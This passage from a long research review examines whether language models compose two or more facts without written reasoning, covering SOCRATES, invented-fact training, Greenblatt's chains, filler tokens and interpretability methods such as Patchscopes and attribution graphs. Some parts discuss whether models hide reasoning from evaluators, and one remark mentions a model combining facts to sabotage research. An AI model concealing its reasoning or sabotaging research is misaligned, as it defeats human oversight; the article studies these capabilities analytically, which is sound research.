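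The filters also leave a skewed mix of question types, so scores for each type are much more informative than the overall average. The best models compose 80% of the time when the bridge entity is a country and only 5% when it is a year. A model with those two rates would average 42.5% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, but 12.5% if only a tenth were country questions.

Another drawback is that the surviving pairs are obscure. If two names share no document among billions, at least one of them is probably not well known. A model may answer both single-hop questions correctly and still recall the facts too weakly to combine them, so the test may understate how well it composes familiar facts. The evidence that familiarity matters is mixed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tried a version of a different test with better-known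 facts. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Removing shared documents may also bias the test against the model. The filter applies only to the right answer, so the subject can still share thousands of documents with wrong answers. For example, a singer might often appear in text with France and never with the country that is the right answer. A model that relies on association may then answer France even if it has also worked out the right answer. A neutral test would need right and wrong answers that are about equally associated with the subject. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because for many question types an obscure subject will rarely appear with any of the possible answers.

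The ablated prompts have a similar drawback. A model that outputs "United States" when Johansson's name is removed may still have composed the two facts when given the full question. The filter discards the case either way. In the invented example above, if the model had composed all 60 of the guessable answers, the true score would be 130 out of 690, or 19%, instead of 11%. If it composes guessable questions no more often than the rest, the filter introduces no bias and 11% is about right. The true score is probably between the two, since easily guessed answers tend to be common ones that a model has also learned well.

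Each model ends up with its own set of questions. A model that can recall more obscure facts is scored on more questions, and the extra ones are likely to be harder. This can make a stronger model look worse than it is when compared with a weaker one.

### Three other designs

SOCRATES uses real facts and tries to remove the shortcuts afterwards. Other tests use invented facts, models whose training text is public, or questions with so many possible answers that association and guessing rarely help. The table shows how each design handles the four ways a model can answer correctly without composing the facts.

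| Design | Subject-answer shortcut | Memorised composite fact | Relation-answer shortcut | Bridge entity in the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES | Deletes pairs found together in searched text | Mostly removed by the same search | Ablated prompts | Removes revealing names |
| Invented facts | Impossible if the two facts stay in separate documents | Impossible unless training states it | Comparison with chance | Depends on the invented names |
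| Open training text | Can be checked for each pair | Can be checked | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test |
| Many possible answers | Unlikely, because the facts are unrelated | Unlikely, for the same reason | Best single guess is right less than 5% of the time | Rare, because the bridge is usually a number |

### Invented facts

A model can't have read a made-up fact before. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used this idea to test Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 chains about a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing.

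They fine-tuned the models on these facts, which means they trained already trained models further. For 450 of the chains, the training text included both the single facts and the two-hop question with its answer, to teach the models what kind of answer was wanted. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, always in separate documents. They tested whether the models could answer two-hop questions about those 243. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

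The two facts about Russ must appear in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues also ran a version with both facts in the same document. They point out that this lets a model learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", which brings back the subject-answer shortcut that the invented names were meant to rule out.

Besides counting right answers, they checked for guessing by comparing the probability two of the models gave to the correct city with the probability given to cities from questions about other people. A model that has only learned that the answer is some city from the story will give both equal probability. A model that has partly worked out where Russ's spouse was born should give the correct city more, even if it doesn't rank it first. This comparison can reveal weak composition that counting right answers would miss.

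The drawback is that failure is hard to interpret, because a model can fail the fully invented test and still be able to compose facts it learned in the ordinary way. All four models scored at chance on the 243 chains. But when Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact and used a real one for the second, Llama 3 8B got about 20% of the two-hop questions right. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to name the language's creator. Something about learning facts in fine-tuning makes them harder to combine.

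Balesni and colleagues consider the half-invented version definitive because shortcuts can't produce scores above chance. This is persuasive for questions about favourite programming languages, since nothing about a made-up person's name suggests Scala, but less so for some others. For example, their fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland from the name and then use a real fact about the country. Some questions also have few plausible answers, such as which style of programming a language belongs to. These problems probably inflate the 20% somewhat, but they don't affect every question and are unlikely to explain all of it.

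In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch rather than teaching them facts by fine-tuning. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy, which made it possible to ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

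They split these people into two groups. The training text could include both single facts and two-hop statements about the first group, but only single facts about the second. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group, so nobody in the second group ever served as a link in a two-hop statement. After this training, Karmim and colleagues gave the models practice on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group, then tested them on the rest of that group and on the second group.

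Only the second group provides a test that shortcuts can't pass. The remaining people in the first group did not appear in the practice questions, but the earlier training text included two-hop statements about that group, so a model could answer correctly by recalling a memorised composite fact. Some models did well on those people, but none did better than chance on the second group. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations with particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

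This is about as much control over training text as an experiment can have, but it makes the experiment less realistic. The main models had about 124 million parameters, the text was generated from templates, and the only links between people were friendship and enmity. Karmim and colleagues found the same failure at 774 million parameters in a basic version of the experiment, and argue that size isn't the problem. But a model of that size is still tiny by 2026 standards, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether ordinary text, in which related facts often appear near each other, would teach a model to compose.

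### Open training text

Another way to deal with unknown training data is to test only models whose data is public. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are the main example. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches everything OLMo 2 32B trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search covers both the web text used at the start of training and the examples of good answers used at the end.

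Researchers using these models don't have to assume that one corpus resembles another. Besides deleting suspicious questions, they could sort questions by how often the two names appear together, match them for fame, and check whether accuracy rises with the co-occurrence count. They could also read the documents that contain both names to see whether the text states the composite fact or only mentions the names.

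Recognising names is still difficult. *OLMoTrace* searches the training text for exact stretches of a model's output, so it won't find a subject and an answer that appear together in different words. The labels in *LMEnt* solve this, but they cover only 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and took five days to produce on eight high-end graphics processors. At the same speed, labelling 4.6 trillion tokens would take those eight processors more than 17 years, or a thousand of them about seven weeks. That is expensive for an academic group, but a large company could easily afford it.

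The bigger limitation is that the findings apply only to open models. A stronger commercial model might not rely on shortcuts for the same types of questions as OLMo 2, and its developer would have to run the same analysis to find out.

### Chains with many possible answers

Greenblatt's approach needs no access to training text because its questions connect real facts in ways that nobody would have reason to write about. Two examples are which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, and who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium.

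Each question starts with a numerical fact, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a US state or the winner of an award in a certain year. Further steps can follow, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. Greenblatt chose the templates so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and applied the same rule to the intermediate steps.

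Greenblatt also avoided first hops that are too familiar. The phrase "17th US president" appears beside Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then need only one lookup instead of two. A search for the subject and the final answer would miss this problem because it involves the link between the subject and the bridge entity.

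Unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt didn't search for documents containing both the subject and the answer. Some pairs surely appear together. Technetium has atomic number 43, and the 1943 chemistry prize went to George de Hevesy, who worked on radioactive elements and probably appears in texts that mention technetium. But so do many other chemists, so the association does little to single out de Hevesy. A shortcut is useful when the subject is more strongly associated with the right answer than with the alternatives, and arbitrary arithmetic rarely produces such pairs.

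To check that the questions were fair, Greenblatt gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 with written reasoning allowed. It answered 96.8% correctly, and 99.7% of the single-hop questions, which shows that the questions have clear answers. Other models may not know all the facts, though, and the headline scores include questions for which a model lacks one of them. A weak model's low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as poor composition. Latent composability is designed to separate the two.

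Greenblatt also acknowledges that the questions aren't very diverse. Nearly all of them use a number as an intermediate step, and a model might be good at using numbers to look things up without being able to compose other kinds of facts. The test also depends on the model answering without hidden reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked the answer wrong if the response contained any reasoning. Greenblatt estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning or something similar substantially inflated its score.

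A test with real facts is also useful for only a limited time once it is public, because later models may train on its questions. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani suspected that something like this explained how well GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its reasoning, so he wrote 24 new prompts to check. Most were multi-hop questions, and Astra did at least as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every one.

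New questions rule out memorised answers to those exact questions, but not helpful associations between the names in them. Subramani partly addressed this by shortening one long question a step at a time. The original begins with Albert Einstein's birth city and goes through a river, a capital and an airport to reach a chemical element. Astra answered it correctly 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62% when the question named the city, 70% when it named the river and 100% when it named the capital. The final answer was the same throughout, so a guess that ignored the starting point would have done equally well on every version. The pattern fits a model that works through the steps and sometimes fails at one, although Einstein's name being more weakly associated with the answer than the later names could also contribute. The demonstration is small, with one chain and 20 to 50 attempts at each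 version, but the method would work just as well on a large set of questions and needs no access to the training text.

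## How well do models compose facts when shortcuts are excluded?

In late 2024, the best models could rarely compose facts without written steps unless the bridge entity was a country. Yang and colleagues ran their SOCRATES test on 41 models. The table gives latent composability for two leading commercial models of the time.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |
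| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o reached 92.8% with chain of thought, so it had the facts and could combine them when it wrote out its reasoning. Its difficulty was in combining them without writing out the steps.

The overall scores are mostly scores for year questions. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions (2.3%) have a country as the bridge entity. If all the others had a year as the bridge entity, the rates in the table would produce overall scores of 8.4% for Claude and 7.5% for GPT-4o, almost exactly what the two models got. Quoting 8% as the rate at which models of that period composed facts is therefore misleading.

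Each model's country score comes from at most 166 questions, so its margin of error is at least about six percentage points. The small difference between Claude and GPT-4o could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between countries and years is far too large for that.

Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, though the scoring may understate the gain because larger models are tested on harder questions. Even the best of the 41 models failed nearly all the year questions.

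### Why would countries be easier?

Yang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the cause is the training text, which may give models more practice at combining facts through countries than through years. This is plausible because a text that places someone in a country often also mentions the country's language, currency or laws, and a model that can recall the country will predict those words better. Few texts require a reader to work out a year and then recall what else happened in it.

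Karmim and colleagues' training experiment on invented people is consistent with this explanation. Even when their models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy, they failed to compose them. The researchers tried nine ways of adding two-hop material to the training text, and none helped with people who had appeared only in single facts. However, they varied which people the models practiced on, not the type of bridge entity. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text that combines facts through years as often as through countries.

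Another possible reason is that a vague memory is often enough to pick the right country, whereas a year that is off by one leads to a different Nobel laureate. A surname can also hint at someone's nationality without naming the country. The first hop would then be partly a guess, though the second would still be genuine. Testing the model on prompts that leave out the subject would not reveal this, because they remove the hint along with the name.

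### When does composition appear during training?

Yang and colleagues also studied how the ability develops, using OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers can therefore check the exact sequences (stretches of text processed in one go) used in training and find when the model starts to get each fact right.

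OLMo 7B eventually answered 13 of 110 eligible cases correctly. In 12 of those 13, the right answer appeared only after the model had learned both single facts.

A model that composes the two facts should learn the two-hop answer last, since it can't combine facts it hasn't learned. A subject-answer shortcut needs neither fact, so it could appear at any time. If the two facts and the two-hop answer were learned in random order, the two-hop answer would come last in about four of 13 cases, and the chance of it coming last in 12 or more would be less than one in 50,000.

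Beating random order is only weak evidence against a shortcut, though, because a direct link between two names that rarely appear together might also take longer to learn than either single fact. The order and the check on the training sequences together make a shortcut unlikely here. The study shows that composition can emerge from ordinary training text, but 13 successes in one small model are too few to show how common it is.

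### Two and three hops in newer models

Balesni and colleagues described the earlier evidence on answering two-hop questions without written steps as mixed and inconclusive. In January 2026, Greenblatt published much stronger results on chains of unrelated facts, where always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

Greenblatt ran the models with and without filler tokens, which are text unrelated to the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

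| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, so it may only have been guessing on three hops. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

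*ImplicitHop* found similar two-hop scores using different questions and models, which makes it less likely that Greenblatt's result for Gemini is specific to one dataset.

The drop from two hops to three suggests that Gemini recalls the facts in sequence and often fails at one of the steps. With filler, its accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, so it kept 57% of its accuracy. If a fourth hop had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, Gemini would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly, but it did little or no better than guessing. Besides the risk of error at each step, there may be a limit on how many facts the network can recall in sequence before it has to answer. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the longer questions use somewhat different facts.

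Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which chains Gemini got right and which it got wrong. For example, when asked for the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, Gemini answered correctly when N was described as Alexander Pushkin's age at death, but incorrectly when N was described as the atomic number of nickel.

### Why meaningless text helps

Filler numbers raised Gemini's three-hop score from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. The filler is the same for every question and the model doesn't choose it, so the model can't use it to write notes. But each number the model processes gives it another position at which to work on the question before it has to answer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

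Gemini's 60% in Greenblatt's post is its score with filler, though the model still answers without writing any reasoning. Greenblatt says the score only drops to 46% without filler. Greenblatt considers the 60% more relevant to safety, because models usually have some text available that they could use in the same way. But the 46% is fairer for comparisons with tests that didn't use filler, including SOCRATES.

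### Recalling several facts is easier than chaining them

In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. Gao turned this into two test questions on a prediction market. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

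Models could have seen the answer to that question, which had been public for almost three years. But Greenblatt also tested them on similar sums, and they did nearly as well. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini got 89.0% with filler. Subject-answer shortcuts can't easily explain this, because hardly any text would mention two unrelated facts and their sum.

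In Gao's harder question, which adds a step, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. On a set of similar questions, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%.

Opus 4.5 almost certainly knows which element has which number, since it got nearly all the single-hop questions in the main test right. It can also work out most of the sums. What it can rarely do is compute a sum and then use the result to look up an element. Dividing each model's score on the harder set by its score on the easier one suggests that this last lookup works about 9% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 40% of the time for Gemini. (The two sets contain slightly different facts, so these are approximate.)

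In another of Greenblatt's experiments, the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed for each hop, and repeated them. Opus 4.5 then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, so it can follow a chain without writing out the steps. The hard part seems to be recalling a fact from memory when the cue is something the model has only just worked out.

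Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve in the models' favour. That seems right for Gemini, but results on the harder question show that the ability was still uneven at the start of 2026.

### Why Greenblatt's scores can't be compared with SOCRATES

Gemini's 60% and GPT-4o's 7.6% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that models became eight times better at composing facts. Greenblatt did not check co-occurrence counts, so some of the right answers may come from shortcuts. The 60% also includes lucky guesses, which SOCRATES tries to filter out. Filler and 20 worked examples in the prompt also helped Gemini.

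Other differences put Gemini at a disadvantage. Its score includes any questions for which it lacked one of the facts, and many of the chains have a year as the bridge entity, the type that the 2024 models failed on.

A comparison within Greenblatt's test is safer, because GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the same kinds of question. GPT-4's score of 9.7% also suggests that simple associations are not enough for a high score, since it was trained on a lot of text about chemistry and famous people and should otherwise have done better. A newer model may have learned more such associations from more text, but it would need a great many to account for a rise to 60%.

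Someone could settle this with fairly little work by running the SOCRATES document search on Greenblatt's questions and scoring only those whose subject and answer never appear together in the searched documents. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have published SOCRATES scores for Gemini 3 Pro or any newer model.

The remaining doubt is whether Gemini was secretly reasoning. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to have inflated the scores much, and several observations support that view. Greenblatt limited each reply to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for written steps, and raising the limit barely changed the scores. Gemini also did no better than the other models on four-hop questions. With reasoning allowed, Opus 4.5 answered over 95% of questions correctly at every number of hops, so a model that often reasoned in secret should have done well on four-hop questions too.

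### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, a newer model had gone well beyond these limits. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra always got the shortest version of the question about Albert Einstein's birth city right, while Sol never scored above 30% on any version.

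Another prompt asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. Subramani then replaced "sake" with a description that required the model to identify a country from its flag and then that country's national drink. Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once. A model could guess the answer because there are few very famous physicists, but Sol could have guessed too.

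Hidden reasoning is less of a concern here than with Gemini. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts by each model. Astra also got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had used hidden step-by-step reasoning.

Larger tests without written reasoning show the same jump. On 1,000 artificial lookup chains of up to ten steps, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. The prompt probably supplies the links in these chains, in which case the test measures how well a model follows a chain, not how well it recalls facts. On some long but simple tests with only one variable to track, Astra could also use statistical tricks to predict the result. This shortcut differs from a link between two names, and it means a high score on a long chain doesn't prove the model followed every step.

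It is unclear why Astra is so much better. Reports described it as a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. Subramani suggests that looping could help because it gives the network several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This would address Opus 4.5's difficulty with the element questions, where it had to recall a fact after working out the cue.

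However, the reports may be wrong. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that the journalist behind one of them may have meant another technique or misunderstood this one. He also points out that a larger model would also do more of its computation before each token. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, not to looping. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

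### Which claims are out of date?

The best language models can now compose two facts without written steps. This ability isn't limited to questions where the bridge entity is a country, since Gemini did well on chains that run through numbers. The SOCRATES scores are still good evidence about the models of 2024, but they are weak evidence about what a leading model can do now.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (October 2026) repeats the claim that making models larger does not by itself solve the compositionality gap, citing Press and colleagues' work on GPT-3. The best models are now better at composition than GPT-3 was, although the claim could easily be read to suggest otherwise. Their results don't contradict it, because Gemini 3 Pro and Astra differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. The paper also identifies the second hop as the bottleneck, and Opus 4.5's trouble with the element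 questions supports that.

Small models still often fail to combine facts, even when they know them well. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. It counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered several differently worded questions about it. Three of the models were about equally reliable on single facts, but on questions that needed two facts, Qwen3 8B made no errors, Qwen2.5 7B got 12% wrong and DeepHermes 3 got 47% wrong.

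If there are only two possible answers, a 47% error rate is about what guessing would produce. Each figure also comes from 25 questions or fewer. The two-fact questions have no bridge entity, since the model recalls two dates side by side and compares them. That makes them closer to Greenblatt's sums than to SOCRATES. It also makes the failures more striking, because recalling facts side by side should be easier than chaining them. Letting the models write out their reasoning fixed 70% to 75% of the failures.

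The stricter check on knowledge excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed a simpler check, in which the model had to answer each single question correctly only once. Some failures counted as composition failures in other tests may therefore come from unreliable knowledge of the individual facts. But using the simpler check raised the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, far too little to explain why GPT-4o failed at more than nine in ten SOCRATES questions.

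Tests that exclude shortcuts may also understate what models can do in practice. Another reader asked Greenblatt when a model would need to combine facts it had never seen together, for example to sabotage research. Greenblatt replied that the information needed for such a task is likely to be much more closely associated than the facts in the test.

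## Can a model's internal activity show which route it took?

Test scores can show that a model composes facts, but not how it reached a particular answer, so researchers have looked for the bridge entity inside the network. If a model answers the Johansson question by composition, its internal state should represent the year 1984 early enough for later layers to use it. Replacing that representation with one for another year should change the answer to the country that hosted the Summer Games in that year.

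The first condition is the easiest to check, but it isn't enough. A model may recall Johansson's birth year, films and nationality whenever it reads her name, and still get its answer from a direct link between her name and the United States. Zhang and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, note that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

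Failing to find the bridge entity is also weak evidence that it is missing. Many studies use the logit lens, which converts a state from a middle layer into words as if it came from the last layer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tried this on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5 7B had learned. The lens ranked the entity among the top ten words for 78% of the facts at the point where the text stated it, but for at most 0.1% at the bridge, where the model has to infer it. The lens may therefore miss information that the model has, which makes it hard to interpret results such as the missing film director in Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment.

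### Does recalling the bridge entity affect the answer?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the first and third conditions on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a measure of how strongly the model recalls him.

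To see whether the recall depended on the description, they changed the prompt. They first replaced the song, for example "Superstition" with "Thriller", and compared recall of Stevie Wonder. At the best layer, the original wording gave higher recall for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance would give 50%. They then kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original wording gave higher recall for 63% of prompts in the smallest model and 76% in the largest.

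The second comparison, which changes the relation, is more useful for detecting shortcuts. Changing the song could affect recall simply because "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder often appear together in text. The second comparison leaves that association in place, so its result suggests that the word "singer" had some effect on recall.

For the second hop, the researchers asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity with a consistency score:

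C = −½ H(p₁, p₂) − ½ H(p₂, p₁)

Here p₁ is the model's probability distribution over next tokens for the one-hop prompt, and p₂ is the distribution for the two-hop prompt. H is cross-entropy, which grows as the two distributions diverge, so a higher C means the model responds more alike to both prompts. The researchers then nudged the internal state x in the direction that raises the recall score R fastest:

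x(α) = x + α∇R(x)

The test succeeds if C starts to rise as α increases from zero. It succeeded for 64% of prompts in the model with 7 billion parameters, 65% in the one with 13 billion and 61% in the one with 70 billion. A network with random weights scored 50%. Larger models were therefore better at the first hop but not the second, which the researchers suggest could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size.

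In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is less impressive than it sounds. If the first test succeeds 71% of the time and the second 64%, both will succeed about 45% of the time even if they have nothing to do with each other. The result shows that each hop left some trace, but not that the two were linked. (The calculation is rough, because the best layers for the two tests differ slightly.)

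Some types of question gave much stronger results. In the largest model, both tests succeeded more than 64% of the time for 12 of the 52 types. One type that had strong results in all three models asks for the national anthem of the country led by a particular president. The bridge entity in these questions is a country, and models in the SOCRATES test also composed facts best when the bridge entity was a country.

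This experiment tests only a weak form of the third condition. It records the direction of a tiny change, so recalling Stevie Wonder could influence the output without deciding the answer. The researchers acknowledge that another pathway may matter more. They also examined one layer and one position at a time, so they may have missed composition spread across several layers or positions.

### Does the bridge entity appear early enough?

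In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined when each entity appears in a model's internal activity. They wrote 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono.

Biran and colleagues first used ablated prompts to remove guessable questions. For example, they excluded the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang, Kassner and colleagues say that this study overlooked subject-answer shortcuts. That seems too harsh, since the second prompt is meant to detect them. But it won't catch a memorised composite fact that the model recalls only when the prompt includes the word "performer". Biran and colleagues also did not search any training text, where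 "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" must appear together in a great many documents.

To read the internal states they used Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a form of activation patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal state with a state from another input. The steps are:

1. Run the two-hop prompt and save the state at one position in one layer, such as the end of "the performer of Imagine".
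2. Give the model a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and so on) and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the state at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue.

If the model then describes John Lennon, the saved state must have contained information about him. This method can work in early layers, where the logit lens usually fails. Biran and colleagues repeated the test for every pair of layers and sampled three continuations each time. For a model with 32 layers, that is about 3,000 continuations per position. A single continuation that names Lennon counts as a success, so some successes are probably accidental.

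The table shows how often they found the bridge entity at the end of its description. It also gives the average layer where each entity first appeared when the model answered correctly. For the final answer, they looked at the last position in the prompt.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | First layer, bridge | First layer, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
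| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears before the final answer on average, as composition requires. But in three of them, it appears about as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The models could recall both facts separately in the wrong cases, so they had often completed the first hop and failed at the second. This is the clearest evidence that finding the bridge entity doesn't show that a model used it.

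Biran and colleagues also tested whether information travels from the description to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They blocked the flow of information from the end of the description to the last position, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also searched the last position for the bridge entity. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases.

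This is almost as consistent with a shortcut as with composition. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the description ends with the subject, "Imagine". A direct link from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" would probably start at the same position, so blocking that position would disrupt both routes.

### What back-patching repairs

*Hopping Too Late* suggests that models give wrong answers because they identify the bridge entity too late. Different layers store different facts, so if a model identifies John Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later when the answer was wrong, by three layers in Llama 3 8B and by less in the other three. In the remaining two models, it appeared slightly earlier.

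Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the network again, so that the earlier layers could process the later state. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

These are best-case figures, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and nobody would know in advance which to use. Still, the result shows that many failures don't come from missing knowledge. It also supports Subramani's suggestion that looping could help a model compose, since looping also lets the model use its layers again. It might explain why Claude Opus 4.5 struggled in Greenblatt's tests to look up an element from a number it had just worked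 out, although nobody has published a similar analysis of that model.

However, a repair doesn't show which route the model took. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last position than at the end of the description. Patchscopes had already found the right answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failed cases. Moving the state at that position to an earlier layer may only have strengthened an answer that was already there, whether it came from composition or from association.

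### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues used Patchscopes to investigate why models compose facts so much better through countries than through years. They tested Mistral 7B on SOCRATES questions for which it knew both facts, and found the bridge entity in its internal activity more often when the entity was a country than when it was a year. Poor performance on year questions may therefore start at the first hop. For example, a model might know Scarlett Johansson's birth year when asked for it but not recall it while reading "the year Scarlett Johansson was born".

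Part of the difference could come from the method. There are fewer countries than most other kinds of entity, and their names are common, so a model is more likely to produce the right one by accident. A fairer comparison would use only year questions and measure whether the year appears more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known test of the third condition comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The subject is Dallas, the bridge entity is Texas and the final answer is Austin.

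The researchers couldn't read the steps from individual neurons, because one neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks. Instead, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million "features" that are usually easier to interpret. For example, one feature might be active for text about Texas, and another when the model is about to name a capital. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features affected which others on the way to the answer, and grouped features with similar meanings.

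The graph for this prompt contains several paths:

- The features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- The features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model name some capital city.
- The Texas group and the "name a capital" group both push the model towards "Austin".
- The Dallas features also push directly towards "Austin", without going through Texas.

The first three make up the two-hop route, and the last looks like a subject-answer shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both two-step and shortcut reasoning.

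Because the graph describes the substitute model and not Claude itself, the researchers tested it by changing Claude's internal states. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group of features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt mentioned California, so the second hop must have used the state they had inserted. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activation, which suggests that this part of the network works best with states.

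This is much stronger evidence of composition than finding Texas in the network, because a model that relied on the direct link would have kept answering "Austin". But the experiment artificially replaces the old state with the new one, so it shows that the two-hop route can determine the answer, not how much it contributed originally. The Dallas prompt is also a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

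The SOCRATES filter would have removed this question because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, yet the model did compose the facts. This supports the suspicion that removing questions whose subject and answer appear in the same documents discards real cases of composition along with the shortcuts.

### Can one answer come from both routes?

A model gives each possible next token a score and usually picks one with a high score. Several paths can add to the same score. If composition and a shortcut both raise the score for "Austin", each can be responsible for part of the answer, so asking which one the model used may be the wrong question.

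Suppose that without either path, "Austin" would score 3 points below its closest rival. The table shows the lead "Austin" has in three invented cases, assuming the two paths' contributions add together.

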